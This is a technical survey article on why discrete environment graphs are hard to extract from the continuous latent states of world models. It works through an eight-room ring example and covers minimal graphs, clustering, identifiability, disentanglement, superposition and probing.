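# Why a discrete graph of the environment is hard to read from continuous latent states

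## What it means to read an environment graph from latent states

A world model is a learned system, usually a neural network, that predicts how an environment responds to an agent's actions. The network stores a running summary of past events as a vector, which is a list of real numbers. The environment itself may be much simpler, a finite set of places joined by moves, which can be drawn as a graph of dots and arrows. In the 1990s, researchers tried to recover such graphs from the vectors of recurrent networks, which update a memory vector at every step, after training them on small artificial languages. More recent work studies control policies and transformers trained on walks through simulated rooms.

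The *environment graph* has one node for each true state of the environment and a directed edge for each possible move, labelled with the action taken. Raju, Guntupalli and colleagues (2022), in *Space is a latent sequence*, assign each node one observation and let several nodes share the same one. *A Biologically Interpretable Cognitive Architecture for Online Structuring of Episodic Memories* (2025) uses much the same definition, a graph plus a mapping from nodes to observations. An observation shared by more than one node is *aliased*. It does not tell the agent which of those nodes it is at, so the agent has to rely on its history. The *latent state* is the vector in which the model summarises the observations and actions so far.

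### The eight-room ring

Eight rooms are arranged in a circle, and an agent can move clockwise or counterclockwise between them. Moving clockwise takes it from room 1 to room 2 and so on to room 8, then back to room 1. The agent perceives only the colour of its current room, not its number.

| Room | Colour | One move clockwise | One move counterclockwise | Two moves clockwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
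| 1 | yellow | red | red | green |
| 2 | red | green | yellow | red |
| 3 | green | red | red | blue |
| 4 | red | blue | green | red |
| 5 | blue | red | red | green |
| 6 | red | green | blue | red |
| 7 | green | red | red | yellow |
| 8 | red | yellow | green | red |

Suppose the agent has just moved clockwise from a red room into a green one. It could be in room 3 or room 7. It is in room 3 if the room before the red one was yellow, and in room 7 if that room was blue. A recurrent network keeps its history only in its memory vector, so that vector must distinguish the two cases for the network to predict the colour two moves later. A transformer can look back over the whole history at each step, so it can make the same prediction even if its current vector doesn't distinguish them.

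Aliasing occurs in software as well as in mazes. *The GUI Is Not the State* (2026) describes how two histories can end on the same screen, yet the same click can have different results because the histories differ in something the screen does not show.

### Same futures

Automata theory has had an answer since the 1950s to the question of which rooms should have their own node. Marzouk (2020) gives it for formal languages in *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines*. Two strings are equivalent if appending the same suffix to both always produces two strings that are either both in the language or both outside it. By the Myhill-Nerode theorem, a finite automaton can recognise a language exactly when this relation sorts all strings into finitely many classes. The smallest such automaton is unique and has one state per class.

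For an agent moving among rooms, histories take the place of strings, and colours take the place of membership. Two states or histories have the *same futures* if every action sequence gives the same observations from both or, where chance plays a part, the same probabilities of observations. Merging all nodes with the same futures gives the *minimal graph*, and no experiment limited to acting and observing could justify a larger one.

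Rooms 3 and 7 on the ring are hard to tell apart. Both are green and have two red neighbours, so a single move in either direction cannot distinguish them, but two moves clockwise lead to blue from room 3 and to yellow from room 7. The standard way to find such differences is to group the rooms by colour, split any group whose members' moves lead to different groups, and repeat until nothing changes. On the ring, the first pass separates the four red rooms, since no two have the same colours on the same sides, but leaves rooms 3 and 7 together. The second pass splits them because room 4, clockwise from room 3, and room 8, clockwise from room 7, are now in different groups. This leaves eight nodes, so the ring is its own minimal graph.

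Dedieu, Lehrach and colleagues (2024) describe a similar pair in *Learning Cognitive Maps from Transformer Representations for Efficient Planning*. They trained transformers on random walks through simulated rooms of 15 by 20 positions, with only four distinct observations and a 4-by-4 patch that occurred twice. Their transformer compresses its summary into one of a finite list of codes, which provide the graph's nodes. A version trained to predict only the next observation was right 98.9% of the time, but its graph merged positions whose neighbours looked identical. A path-finding program that used this graph improved on the route the agent had already walked in just under 7% of the test problems. Training on the next three observations left prediction accuracy at about 99% and raised the share of improved routes to 99.6%.

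For example, in the ring, a single node for rooms 3 and 7 still correctly predicts red in both directions. But the merged node has edges to both room 2 and room 6, so the graph contains a route from room 2 to room 6 with one move clockwise and then one counterclockwise. In the building, those moves lead back to room 2, and room 6 is four moves away.

So high accuracy one step ahead is weak evidence that a model has the right nodes. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a more extreme case, a variant of Connect Four played on a board 1,000 rows high until the board is full. A program that has no information about the board and picks one of the seven columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of states.

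### The extraction map

An *extraction map* is the rule that assigns each latent state to a node of the extracted graph. It divides the latent space into regions, one for each node. Write *z* for a latent state and *e(z)* for its node. Let *F(z, a, o)* be the model's next latent state after action *a* and the new observation *o*, and let *T(n, a)* be the node that the edge for *a* reaches from node *n*. The map must commute with the transitions:

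*e(F(z, a, o)) = T(e(z), a)*

for every latent state that the model reaches and every action. In words, assigning a node and then following the edge gives the same node as updating the latent state and then assigning. If a vector lies in the region for room 3 and the agent moves clockwise, the updated vector has to lie in the region for room 4. Sorting vectors by current colour fails this at once, because the red node would need clockwise edges to green, blue and yellow.

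Commuting alone does not guarantee that the map distinguishes the rooms. A graph with one node and two loops satisfies the equation. So does a ring folded in half, which pairs room 1 with 5, 2 with 6, 3 with 7 and 4 with 8. Every edge of the folded ring is correct, but one of its four nodes stands for both the yellow room and the blue one. The map must therefore also send latent states from two rooms to different nodes whenever some action sequence gives different observations from those rooms. The folded ring also shows why merging rooms 3 and 7 cannot remain a local mistake. If the map commutes, that merger forces it to merge room 4 with room 8, and then room 5 with room 1, which have different colours.

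Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, set nearly the same two conditions for environments with continuous states. Encoding the state after a true transition must give the same vector as encoding the state before it and applying the model's learned dynamics, and no two states may share a vector. Their map goes from states to vectors, whereas an extraction map goes from vectors to nodes and so can assign many vectors to one room. They also warn of the same trivial solution, in which the latent states collapse and become easy to predict.

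Both requirements presuppose that the history determines which room the agent is in. Early in a walk it may not, and the latent state may then hold a *belief state*, a probability distribution over the rooms where the agent might be. On the ring this phase can be short, because an agent that has a correct map and keeps moving clockwise reaches the yellow or the blue room within three moves.

### The usual procedure

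Most attempts to build a graph from latent states follow a recipe like this one:

1. Run the model on many sequences and record its latent state at every step.
2. Divide the recorded vectors into groups.
3. For each group and each action, count how often the next vector falls into each group.
4. Drop the rare transitions.
5. Merge equivalent nodes.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, review decades of work on this method and apply it to networks that classify strings of 0s and 1s. They group the networks' vectors with a standard clustering algorithm and keep only the most frequent transition for each group and symbol. They also state the hypothesis behind both steps, that a well-trained network's vectors already lie in fairly well-separated clusters that correspond to the states of some automaton.

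*Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* (2020) reports networks whose activations jump between clusters like an automaton changing state. For one test language, merging the equivalent clusters left five states, which formed the smallest automaton for that language. This is a favourable case, because the networks were trained with noise in their recurrent units and the languages were tiny. Still, it shows that clustering activations and merging equivalent clusters can recover the correct automaton without an analyst guiding the result.

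The last two steps both simplify the graph, but they carry different risks. Merging nodes that truly have the same futures leaves the graph's predictions unchanged. *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2018) notes that the raw machine generally has more states than it needs, so merging is usually necessary. Dropping rare transitions does change the predictions, and it relies on the analyst's assumption that those transitions are errors.

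### Uses of the graph, and two claims it may support

Planning is the most practical reason to want a graph. In *Fast exploration and learning of latent graphs with aliased observations*, Lázaro-Gredilla, Deshpande and colleagues (2023) point out that an agent with only a forward model has to plan by imagining one action sequence after another, while an agent with a graph can search it. An agent with a graph can also delete an edge when a door closes, reuse part of the graph in a new building, or mark the node where it left something. At the time, they knew of no agent with a vector-valued latent state that yielded a graph of an aliased environment, and they wrote that a way to extract one "is yet to be shown".

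Dedieu and colleagues compared sampling imagined walks with searching a graph. An ordinary transformer that sampled 100 walks per problem found an improved route about 30% of the time, and those routes were on average nearly seventeen times the optimal length. Search on the graph from the three-step model almost always found a shortest path. This fits the view in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) that planning often requires much more of a latent state than prediction does.

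People also want the graph so they can understand how a network works. *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2020) reviews how to turn a policy's continuous memory into a finite machine that people can draw and analyse. Another reason is to check whether a model has learned the layout correctly. Vafa and colleagues ran this check on transformers trained on taxi routes in Manhattan, a graph of 4,580 intersections. Nearly all the models' next turns were legal, and a *probe* (a small classifier that learns, from known labels, to read a property off the latent states) recovered the current intersection more than 90% of the time. But when two routes led to the same intersection and had the same destination, the models often allowed different continuations. For the model trained on shortest paths, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66% when the researchers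 forced a detour on 1% of turns.

An extracted graph can be *true of the world*, meaning that its nodes and edges match the environment graph, apart from names, after nodes with the same futures are merged. It can also be *true of the model*, meaning that it reproduces what the network does, including its mistakes. *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (Merrill and Tsilivis, 2022) aims for the second, looking for a finite machine that captures a network's behaviour. *ATLAS* (2026) likewise applies the test of futures to the agent, inferring the hidden states of its decision-making from differences in its later behaviour.

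A graph can be right about the model but wrong about the environment, or the reverse. If a model confuses rooms 3 and 7, a seven-node graph describes the model correctly but not the ring. An analyst who knows the building and splits the merged node gets a correct floor plan, but the graph no longer shows the model's confusion. Similarly, some of the automata that Wang and colleagues extracted classified long strings more accurately than the networks they came from. This suggests that those automata captured the grammar well, but it also means they cannot be exact descriptions of the networks. Dropping rare transitions has a similar effect. In the experiments of Dedieu and colleagues, the agent's apparent position occasionally jumped across the room, in less than 1% of steps after the sixtieth observation. A threshold that removes such jumps improves the map but makes the model look more accurate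 than it is.

A correct map also doesn't show that the network computes with it. *Differentiable Clone-Structured Causal Graphs for End-to-End Cognitive Map Learning from Image Sequences* (Nikzad, Sarbishegi and colleagues, 2026) contrasts its own design, in which the model's transition matrix is the map, with the work of Dedieu and colleagues, in which the map is a separate product passed to an outside solver. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider provide some evidence for this concern. They compared the latent states that three leading world models infer from real observations with those the same models predict without new observations. On a simulated cart and pole, the predictions of the versions trained on images drifted off within 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds, although two of the three kinds of model could still earn high rewards. The environments in that study are continuous, so the result applies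 to graphs only by analogy. But the recipe above normally records vectors that the model computed using the current observation, and a graph built from those vectors could have every edge right even if the model's own predictions don't follow those edges.

Several problems make it hard to establish either claim with this recipe. The data do not determine the latent space's coordinates or distances. A network can spread the code for one room over many units and use the same units for other features. The same room can produce different vectors depending on how the agent got there, and some vectors represent uncertainty about which room the agent is in. A clustering algorithm returns groups whether or not the vectors form any, so it can produce spurious nodes and edges. Where places look alike, there may be no agreed reference graph to judge the result against.

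## Why latent coordinates and distances are not fixed by the data

Clustering, the second step of the usual procedure, groups latent states that are close together. These distances depend on the network's coordinates, and two networks can make identical predictions using very different coordinates. Clustering can therefore identify the rooms correctly in one network but not in the other.

### The reparametrisation argument

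A world model needs three things to make predictions: a starting vector *z₀*, the update rule *F(z, a, o)*, and a decoder *D(z, a)* that gives the probability of each observation after action *a*. Let *φ* be any invertible map of the latent space onto itself. It never sends two vectors to the same place, and its inverse *φ⁻¹* undoes it. Rotations, stretches and smooth warps all qualify. For any such map, one can build a second model as follows:

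1. It starts from *φ(z₀)*.
2. It updates by undoing *φ*, applying the old rule and applying *φ* again: *F′(z′, a, o) = φ(F(φ⁻¹(z′), a, o))*.
3. It predicts by undoing *φ* and applying the old decoder: *D′(z′, a) = D(φ⁻¹(z′), a)*.

At the start, the second model's latent state is *φ* applied to the first model's. If this relation holds at one step, it holds at the next, because *φ⁻¹* cancels *φ* inside the update. It therefore holds at every step, and the second model's decoder gives exactly the same probabilities as the first's for every history, including histories that never came up in training.

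The argument also assumes that observations count for or against a model only through the probabilities the model assigned to them. If so, no data set, however large, can favour one model over the other, even though their axes and distances may have nothing in common.

Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, call a model *identifiable* if different parameter settings always produce different distributions of observations. They use a simulated coin as an example of a model that is not identifiable. A computer draws a number from a bell curve and reports heads unless the number is negative. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio of the curve's mean to its standard deviation, so a mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives the same coin as a mean of 10 with a standard deviation of 20. A million tosses would give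 a close estimate of the ratio but could not determine the mean or the standard deviation. They also allow a looser standard, in which the data determine the parameters except for a stated class of changes, such as reordering the components.

### Stretching two rooms into the wrong clusters

Suppose a network trained on the eight-room ring has two latent states for each of the green rooms, 3 and 7. Its predictions depend only on the first coordinate. If that coordinate is below 1.5, the network predicts blue after two clockwise moves, and if it is above 1.5, yellow. The second coordinate might be a trace of the path the agent took. Now let *φ* divide the first coordinate by 6 and multiply the second by 4.

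| Room | Original latent state | Latent state after the stretch |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 1) | (0, 4) |
| 7 | (3, 0) | (0.5, 0) |
| 7 | (3, 1) | (0.5, 4) |

The clustering algorithm *k-means* searches for the grouping with the smallest total squared distance between the vectors and the centres of their groups. In the original coordinates, grouping by room puts every vector half a unit from its group's centre, for a total of 4 × 0.25 = 1. Grouping by the second coordinate puts every vector 1.5 units away, for a total of 4 × 2.25 = 9. No other split into two groups has a total below 1, so k-means groups the vectors by room.

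After the stretch, grouping by room gives a clustering error of 4 × 4 = 16, and grouping by the second coordinate gives 4 × 0.0625 = 0.25, so the best grouping now has one vector from each room in each group. The model's threshold has moved from 1.5 to 0.25, and all its predictions are the same as before. The extracted graph has the right number of green nodes, but two clockwise moves from either green node lead sometimes to blue and sometimes to yellow.

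Giving every coordinate the same spread before clustering makes the result independent of the stretch, but doesn't make it correct. Here it turns the four vectors into the corners of a square, where both groupings have the same total squared distance to their cluster means, so the k-means objective doesn't distinguish the rooms from the other grouping. Whitening also removes the correlations between coordinates. This makes the k-means result independent of any invertible linear map, because the whitened vectors can then differ only by a rotation or reflection, which doesn't change distances.

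Nonlinear maps are still a problem. In two or more dimensions, a smooth invertible map can carry any finite list of distinct points to any other such list of the same length. So for any grouping of the recorded vectors, there is a model that makes identical predictions but has coordinates in which that grouping is the best by the k-means criterion.

### What a change of coordinates leaves alone

It would be a mistake to conclude that the graph itself is arbitrary. Suppose *e* is a correct extraction map for the first model. Define *e′(z′) = e(φ⁻¹(z′))* for the second, so that each vector keeps its node when *φ* moves it. Writing *z* for *φ⁻¹(z′)*:

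*e′(F′(z′, a, o)) = e(F(z, a, o)) = T(e(z), a) = T(e′(z′), a)*

The new map commutes with the same transitions *T*, so the second model's graph has the same nodes and edges. In the stretched example, a line at 0.25 on the first axis still separates the two rooms perfectly, but k-means doesn't find that boundary.

The argument undermines statements about axes ("this coordinate measures distance from the yellow room"), distances ("the model represents room 3 as more like room 7 than like room 5") and centres ("this is the typical vector for room 3"). It does not undermine statements about what the model predicts. If two latent states lead to the same predictions after every action sequence, so do their images under *φ*. A method that grouped vectors only by the model's predictions, ignoring where the vectors lie, would therefore return the same groups before and after the stretch. The stretch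 also preserves information about the state, though a simple probe may miss it. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider applied an invertible nonlinear mix to the state of a simulated cart and pole, linear decoding became poor while nonlinear decoding stayed perfect.

The data also determine some distances. Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models*, measure a path through latent space by the length of its decoded path in observation space. They prove that the shortest path by this measure between two points has the same length in any two models that fit the data equally well, provided the decoders are smooth, cover the same set of observations and never map two latent states to the same observation.

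That last condition fails on the ring. If the decoder gives only the current colour, a straight path from a room 3 vector to a room 7 vector can have length zero, since every point along it may decode to green. Decoding the predictions for the next two moves as well would give the path a nonzero length, because those predictions differ between the two rooms.

Syrota and colleagues also mention a distance that is 0 for identical latent states and 1 for all others. It doesn't depend on the latent coordinates, but it is nearly useless. The number of moves between two nodes in a graph is more useful and doesn't depend on the coordinates either. For example, rooms 3 and 7 are four moves apart in every version of the model.

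### Nonlinear mixing and disentanglement

The same difficulty arises in independent component analysis, which tries to recover statistically independent sources from observations that mix them, as when several microphones each pick up several voices. If the mixing is linear and the sources are not Gaussian, the method recovers them up to order and scale. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) showed in *Nonlinear independent component analysis* that nonlinear mixing always leaves infinitely many solutions unless the mixing functions are restricted.

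A construction that Hyvärinen and colleagues credit to Darmois shows why independence alone does not determine the latent coordinates. Given two observed variables, *x₁* and *x₂*, it replaces *x₂* with its rank, between 0 and 1, among the values that *x₂* can take at the current value of *x₁*. This rank is uniformly distributed for every value of *x₁*, so it is independent of *x₁*. The two could therefore be taken for independent sources, even though *x₁* may itself be a mixture. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls this an "absurd case", since by independence alone any observed variable could count as a source. Transforming *x₁* before applying the construction gives another solution for every transformation.

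Many generative models set the distribution of their latent variables in advance. That would rule out the stretch in the example, which changes the variances, but it doesn't fix the coordinates. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that when latent variables have two or more independent coordinates, infinitely many invertible maps leave the distribution unchanged while making every new coordinate depend on every old one.

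In the simplest case, rotating a pair of independent standard Gaussian variables by 45 degrees gives another pair of independent standard Gaussians, each an equal mixture of the original two. The theorem extends this to distributions without rotational symmetry, such as the uniform distribution on a square. So if a representation is *disentangled*, with one coordinate for each factor of variation, there is another that fits the data equally well but is thoroughly entangled.

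The theorem covers arbitrary data sets of separate samples. Locatello and colleagues accept that real data may have structure that a suitable method could use, and *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that some models may naturally converge to the disentangled solution. An agent's data have at least two kinds of structure that the theorem leaves out: order in time and a record of actions.

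### Results that recover more, and their assumptions

Independence is a much stronger condition in time series, because the present value of one source must be independent of every past value of another. Few wrong solutions satisfy this condition. Hyvärinen and colleagues review a proof that if each source depends sufficiently on its own past and is sufficiently non-Gaussian, the data determine the sources up to their order and a separate monotonic rescaling of each. Similar results use an observed extra variable, such as the experimental condition, that changes the distributions of the sources.

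An agent's data are ordered in time, but independent sources are harder to find. The ring has only one hidden variable, the room, so there is nothing to separate. In a rectangular hall, the east–west and north–south positions might be independent, but an inner wall or a habitual route would make them dependent.

Even if the identifiability assumptions held, the data would not fix the scale of each latent coordinate. *World Action Verifier* (2026) relies on a result in which each latent variable depends on only a few of the earlier variables and actions. The data then determine the latents only up to their order and an invertible map of each one, so each coordinate can still be stretched separately. *Temporally Disentangled Representation Learning under Unknown Nonstationarity* (2023) leaves the same freedom when the process switches between unknown regimes, though it recovers the regimes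 themselves up to relabelling. Because k-means groups points by distance, stretching a coordinate can change its clusters even when the coordinates have been correctly separated.

Two results from 2026 do fix distances, because they determine the latent coordinates up to rotation and reflection. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) studies a training method that pulls the latent states of successive observations together while keeping their overall distribution Gaussian, with equal variance in every direction. The theorem assumes that the world's own variables are independent and Gaussian, and that each has correlation *ρ* with its previous value. A linear feature of those variables then has correlation *ρ* over time, a quadratic one *ρ*² and a cubic one *ρ*³ (0.9, 0.81 and 0.729 when *ρ* = 0.9). Any nonlinear distortion therefore makes successive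 latent states less correlated, so the best encoder is linear. Because of the constraint on the distribution, this linear encoder can only rotate or reflect the variables.

They also prove a converse. Among worlds with independent variables, a stationary distribution and additive noise, only the Gaussian ones carry this guarantee.

Klindt and colleagues tested the theorem on images of a simulated arm with two joints. When they sampled the joint angles as the theorem requires, a linear fit between the true and learned variables reached an *R²* (the share of variance explained) of 0.95. When they used pairs of frames from a reinforcement-learning agent's episodes, *R²* never exceeded 0.5. The second data set broke several assumptions at once, so the experiment doesn't show which one mattered. The lower result is still more relevant for analysing an agent that pursues goals.

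Actions come in with Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*. They assume linear dynamics, *z* → *Az + Ba* plus noise, with everything jointly Gaussian, and they add two conditions:

- Every true direction in latent space must be more predictable than any nonlinear feature. If the predictable shares of variance range from 0.5 to 0.8, this fails, since the square of the most predictable variable has a share of 0.8² = 0.64 and beats the weakest direction. A range from 0.7 to 0.8 passes.
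- The agent's actions must vary in every direction even when its state is known.

Under these conditions, every best solution has latent states *Qz* for some rotation or reflection *Q*, and matching dynamics. Zhang and colleagues also prove that every *Q* reaches the same minimum, which is the reparametrisation argument restricted to rotations and reflections. An agent that always walks clockwise around the ring fails the equivalent of their second condition, because its data contain nothing about the counterclockwise edges. Zhang and colleagues show that when actions vary little, a model can have a small training error and still be badly wrong about actions the agent rarely took.

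Neither theorem applies to the ring. Its state is one of eight rooms, not a Gaussian variable, and both theorems, like the other guarantees for continuous variables above, need an observation that determines the state. Seeing green doesn't tell the agent which room it is in. Combining a fixed number of recent observations into one isn't enough for every walk either. Four successive colours identify the room if the agent keeps walking clockwise, but an agent that shuttles between rooms 3 and 4 sees the same colours as one that shuttles between rooms 7 and 8, for as long as both keep shuttling.

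### Discrete states and relabelling

Theorems about discrete hidden states look more suitable, since renaming the nodes is the only change that leaves a graph essentially the same. *Hidden Markov Nonlinear ICA* (2020) combines nonlinear mixing with a hidden state that jumps among finitely many values. Its general theorem requires, among other things, that the number of states is known, the transition probability matrix has full rank, and no state's distribution of observations is a weighted sum of the others'.

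The ring violates the last condition because rooms 3 and 7 both give green every time. With four colours, at most four rooms could satisfy it. If the agent picks its direction by a fair coin, the ring also violates the rank condition, because the matrix rows for rooms 1 and 5 have the same sum as the rows for rooms 3 and 7. With a biased coin, the ring satisfies the rank condition. The number of states is usually one of the things an analyst hopes to learn from the graph.

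Weiss and Nadler (2015), in *Learning Parametric-Output HMMs with Two Aliased States*, described the identifiability of HMMs with aliased states as a long-standing problem with only partial solutions, and solved it for models with exactly two aliased states. The ring has two green rooms and four red ones, so their result does not cover it.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a system that fails them may still be identifiable. The ring is one example, because its moves are deterministic and the agent knows its own actions, so the test of same futures applies. A complete record of the colours that follow every action sequence from one starting room determines the minimal graph up to the names of its nodes, and the ring is its own minimal graph. All eight rooms are therefore identifiable, even though only yellow and blue identify a room on their own and the record does not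 determine the latent coordinates. Real records are finite, so identifying the rooms also requires a limit on their number and a walk varied enough to include the sequences that distinguish them.

Much of this depends on knowing the action labels. *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (2026) treats the case where the actions are hidden. The data first determine the actions only up to a relabelling that could differ between observations. The proof then assumes that the observations form a connected space and that the dynamics vary continuously across it, which forces the relabelling to be the same everywhere. Separate rooms lack this continuity, so with hidden actions the same label might mean clockwise in room 3 and counterclockwise in room 4.

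### Whether separately trained networks agree

The argument so far concerns models that could exist, but training produces particular models and favours some coordinates over others. A unit whose output always lies between −1 and 1 cannot have a value of 4, and a penalty on large weights gives some stretched versions of a model a higher training loss than others. If these constraints always led to sensible distances, the stretched model would matter little in practice to an analyst who clusters latent states.

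In one experiment, Klindt and colleagues added a learned predictor between successive latent states. They note that a flexible predictor could absorb a nonlinear distortion of the latent space, so their theorem no longer rules out such a distortion. In practice it didn't appear. The quality of linear recovery, averaged over five training runs, was 0.989 without a predictor and 0.988 with a flexible one. But the true variables in this test were eight independent Gaussians, the case most favourable to the method.

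Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, covering six methods and seven image data sets, with 50 random seeds for each setting. The seed and the tuning parameters seemed to matter more than the method, and the researchers found no reliable way to identify the well-disentangled models without the true labels. Syrota and colleagues trained the same kind of model twice on gene-activity data from cells. Both runs found similar clusters, but the distances between the clusters changed significantly. This suggests that clustering is more stable in practice than in the worst case, at least when the clusters are well separated in the observations, unlike rooms 3 and 7.

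The largest comparison for recurrent networks comes from Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*. They trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks, using 96 combinations of architecture and settings with 30 seeds each. In one task, the network had to remember the last signal, +1 or −1, on each of three input channels, so there were eight possible memories.

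The first comparison of the networks' vectors used a measure based on their best linear alignment, so rotating or stretching the vectors should have little effect on the result. The geometry still differed systematically between architectures and between activation functions. In some comparisons, a trained and an untrained network of the same architecture were more alike than two trained networks of different architectures. Agreement between runs can therefore reflect the shared architecture rather than the task.

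They next compared graphs. For each network they searched for *fixed points*, latent states that change little or not at all when no signal arrives. A typical network had eight stable fixed points, one for each memory, with unstable ones between them. They started the network 100 times near each fixed point, recorded where it ended up, and drew the results as a directed graph. These graphs were far more alike across architectures than the vectors were, as we would expect from the reparametrisation argument.

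The result is encouraging for graph extraction, but it has limits. The researchers excluded networks with an unusual number of fixed points, which made up fewer than 10% of the total. The edges in their graphs show where a network drifts without input, not labelled moves in an environment. The task also had no aliasing, since each of the eight memories had its own correct output and training directly rewarded the networks for keeping the memories apart.

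## States coded across many units, and several features in the same units

In experiments by Maheswaranathan and colleagues, the eight memories were combinations of three signals, each either +1 or −1. One graph with eight nodes describes them correctly, and so do three graphs with two nodes each. The better description for a network depends on the layout of its latent space.

In a *distributed code*, each node corresponds to a pattern across many units rather than to a single unit. In a *factored code*, different aspects of the state, such as the agent's place, its heading and the status of a door, each have their own subspace (a line, plane or higher-dimensional flat region of the latent space). A feature is any property that a latent state can express, such as "in room 3" or "door open". In *superposition*, a network codes more features than its latent space has dimensions, so their directions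 cannot all be at right angles. One network can combine all three codes.

### Eight rooms in one plane

Suppose a network codes the rooms of the ring as eight vectors of length 1 in a plane, 45 degrees apart. Room 1 is at (1, 0), room 2 at (0.71, 0.71), room 3 at (0, 1), and so on. We can read the room from a latent state by taking the state's dot product with each of the eight vectors, which means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. The agent is in the room whose vector gives the largest dot product, which is 1. The two neighbouring rooms give 0.71, rooms two moves away give 0, and the opposite room gives −1.

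Neither coordinate stands for a room. The first is 0.71 in both room 2 and room 8, and the second is 0 in both room 1 and room 5. An analyst checking one unit at a time would not find a "room 3 unit". But clustering works perfectly, because it compares whole vectors and the eight vectors are distinct. The transitions are also simple, since each clockwise move turns the vector by 45 degrees. A distributed code therefore makes single units hard to read, but it is much less of an obstacle to extracting a graph.

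If each room counts as a feature, these vectors are also in superposition, with eight features in two dimensions. The overlap does no harm because the agent is only ever in one room. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave the original account of when this arrangement is useful, based on small networks trained on artificial data. In one case, a network had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were often active together, it kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three, but it could store more when each feature was rarely active. According to the paper, storing more causes interference between features, which takes a nonlinear step to filter out. Choosing the largest dot product is one such step.

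### Two rooms in the same plane

Suppose the network also represents a goal room, and adds the goal's vector to the current room's vector in the same plane. If the agent is in room 1 and its goal is room 3, the sum is (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1), which points in the direction of room 2. Its dot product with room 2 is 1.41, compared with 1 for rooms 1 and 3. The earlier rule therefore gives room 2, which is neither the agent's position nor its goal.

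If the agent then walks clockwise to room 2, the sum points halfway between rooms 2 and 3, and the rule gives a tie. The reading is correct only in room 3, where the position and the goal are the same.

Adding the position and goal vectors loses information. Addition ignores order, so being in room 1 with goal 3 gives the same vector as being in room 3 with goal 1. The vectors for any two opposite rooms also add up to zero, so the 64 combinations of position and goal produce only 33 different vectors. An extraction map assigns one node to each vector, so no such map can separate combinations that share a vector.

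The network can avoid the problem by giving the goal a plane of its own. Room 1 with goal 3 then becomes (1, 0, 0, 1), and all 64 combinations are distinct. The toy account gives some reason to expect this separation, since sharing a plane is most harmful when an agent always has both a position and a goal.

### Sixty-four nodes or three small graphs

Suppose the agent has four possible headings and the building has a door that can be open or closed. The agent perceives its heading and the door's status along with the colour. There are now 8 × 4 × 2 = 64 joint states, all with different futures, so the minimal graph has 64 nodes. With five actions (move in either direction, turn left or right, and toggle the door), it has 320 edges.

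The same environment is also a product of three small graphs: a ring of eight rooms, a ring of four headings and a pair of door states. Together they have 14 nodes and 26 edges, and each action changes only one graph. The flat graph represents this only implicitly, as sixteen identical copies of the ring of headings. If the closed door blocks the way between rooms 8 and 1, two edges of the room graph depend on the door in the product description. In the flat graph, eight of the 320 edges change, and an analyst has to notice what they have in common.

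A factored code can also mislead a clustering algorithm. Suppose the rooms lie on a circle of radius 1 in one plane, the headings lie on a circle of radius 1 in another, and the door is at +1 or −1 on a fifth axis. An analyst who knows that there are eight rooms might run k-means with eight groups. Grouping by room leaves every vector at a squared distance of 2 from its group's centre. Grouping by heading and door status also makes eight groups, but reduces that squared distance to 1. Because k-means minimizes squared distance, it, too, favours this grouping over the one by room, even though it ignores the rooms.

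Trained networks seem to factor their representations, at least in favourable conditions. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on five hidden processes run in parallel, with their outputs merged into single tokens so that nothing in the data marked the parts. A vector that tracks the whole system jointly would need 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while separate vectors for the five processes would need 5 × 2 = 10. For the building with the door, the equivalent numbers are 63 and 11. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the transformer's activations, and the subspaces of the five processes were close to orthogonal. A wider model also favoured the factored code, even though it had enough dimensions for the joint one.

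When the researchers replaced some tokens with random ones, a model could no longer track the processes separately without losing information. Surprisingly, the transformers still settled on roughly ten dimensions early in training and expanded only later, if at all. Recurrent networks showed a similar but weaker pattern, which became less clear as the networks grew wider.

This is encouraging for an analyst, but the experiment relied on knowing the underlying processes in advance. Shai and colleagues had built all five, so they could isolate each subspace by varying one process while holding the other four fixed. They acknowledge that finding such subspaces without supervision will take new tools.

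### What a successful probe establishes

If a probe correctly predicts the room from the latent state, the state contains enough information to determine the room, in a form the probe can use. This falls short of recovering a graph in two ways.

The analyst must label the nodes before training the probe. A probe can therefore test a proposed set of nodes, but it can't discover a missing one, and it may score just as well on the wrong set. If the latent states distinguish all eight rooms, a sufficiently flexible probe will also score perfectly on the folded ring, which pairs room 1 with room 5 and so on. A flexible probe may also compute something that the network doesn't. Suppose an agent always walks clockwise and its network stores only the last four colours. Those colours determine the room, so the probe can learn to name it even if the network has no code for rooms.

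A probe also reads one latent state at a time. It may correctly identify room 3 before a clockwise move and room 4 afterwards, but this doesn't show that the network computed the second room from the first. A transformer can compute each room separately from the full history.

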